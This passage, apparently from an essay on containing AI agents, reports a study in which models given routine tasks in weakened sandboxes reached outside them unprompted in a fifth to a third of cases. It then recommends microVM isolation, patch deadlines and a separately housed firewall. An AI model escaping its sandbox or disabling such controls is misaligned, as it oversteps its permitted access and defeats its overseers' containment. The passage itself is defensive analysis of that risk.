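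Models also use openings when nobody has told them to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave recent Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though simple measures reduced this by up to 96 per cent. These figures describe how models behave when an opening exists, not how hard a well-built sandbox is to escape.

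Green thinks the evidence can't yet settle the wider dispute, because the laboratories haven't been containing their agents properly. Poor infrastructure and capable models would both produce escapes. The published tests support the narrower conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine is too weak to contain a model with strong hacking skills, and that a minimal microVM is much harder to escape but may still fail.

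The contract company should therefore use a microVM with few devices, start a fresh one for each stage of the work and limit how long it runs. It can't expect the isolation software to be flawless, but it can set a deadline for installing security updates and refuse to run the agent while that software has a known, exploitable flaw. The firewall should run on separate hardware, so that a script that escapes onto the server can't switch it off.
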